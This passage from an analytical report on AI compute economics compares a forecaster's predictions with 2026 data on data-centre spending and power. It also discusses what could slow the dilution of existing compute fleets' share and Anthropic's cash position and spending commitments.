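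AI spending and revenue have grown faster than Dean expected. He forecast that world spending on AI data centres would be $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but by May 2026 Epoch AI expected capital spending to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion during 2026. Dean thought the leading company would reach $50 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Anthropic reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July.

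Dean forecast that the world's AI data centres would need 15 GW of power at the end of 2025, but they had about 30 GW, or around 1.5 kilowatts per H100e. Electricity is therefore a tighter limit than Dean assumed.

Dean predicted who would use AI compute more accurately than who would own it. The weakest prediction seems to be that large companies would crowd out small owners, so that the combined share of American owners outside the biggest firms and owners in the rest of the world would fall from 27% to 14% by the end of 2027. Nvidia's 2026 sales suggest the opposite, mostly because neoclouds have bought so much.

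### What could slow the decline

Sites ready to receive chips are already scarce. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, September 2026) quotes Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, as saying the company could "ship significantly more" but worried about whether customers would install the chips on time. Broadcom's forecast also allowed for uncertain supplies.

Slow installation temporarily helps existing fleets keep their share. A fleet with 3.2 million H100e had 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If it added nothing in 2026, its share would fall to 7.7% with a one-quarter installation delay, or to 9.8% if the delay lengthened to two quarters during the year. Waiting for power connections would mostly postpone the loss by a few months.

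Local opposition could have a larger effect later in the decade. The trade site Compute Forecast, in *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026), estimates that 46 to 70 GW of planned data-centre capacity in seven American states, more than half of it in Texas, could be cancelled or delayed beyond 2030. Even the low estimate is about one and a half times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the start of 2026. However, the site sells advice to developers, and some of these projects might never have gone ahead even without opposition. It expects much less risk for projects already under construction, so opposition probably won't change the shares much in 2027.

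Chip factories may become a tighter limit after that. Dean expected packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of fast memory to limit production through 2027. After 2027, a shortage of factory capacity for processors would slow growth in the number of chips from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25. If each chip kept improving 1.35 times a year, the compute added annually would then grow 1.7 times a year instead of 2.5. A fleet that bought nothing would still lose about half its share in 2028.

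Even if buyers stopped increasing their purchases, the world's stock of compute would keep growing. If annual additions stayed at the 82 million H100e projected for 2027, a fleet that added no chips would lose 38% of its share in 2028 and 27% of the remainder in 2029.

The large cloud companies may be closer to their financial limits than the laboratories are. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or use savings to keep growing at the same pace. In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the leading laboratories getting more compute.

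The obstacle would grow if those laboratories ran out of other people's compute to absorb. Epoch AI calculates that to keep growing fourfold a year after that, they would need world spending on AI to more than double every year. Spending of about $1 trillion already equals almost 1% of the world's economic output, so Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

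A general shortage of chips or power would slow dilution but could speed absorption. If the world's compute only doubled each year while the laboratories' compute tripled, their share would double in about 1.7 years, faster than in Epoch AI's illustration. An owner who bought nothing would keep more of its share but would also get better offers for its machines. Outside compute would last longer only if its owners refused those offers or if the laboratories had less money to spend.

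Anthropic shows some signs of strain. Nolan reports that the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mostly because of expensive short-term compute, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, though growing 47% every quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay for nearly four years of compute at the third-quarter rate.

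But Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is more than 20 years of compute at that rate. These commitments will keep adding to its share as long as it can pay. If its revenue fell far short of what it owed, its suppliers could take machines back, and the outside share could rise quickly unless another laboratory rented those machines first.
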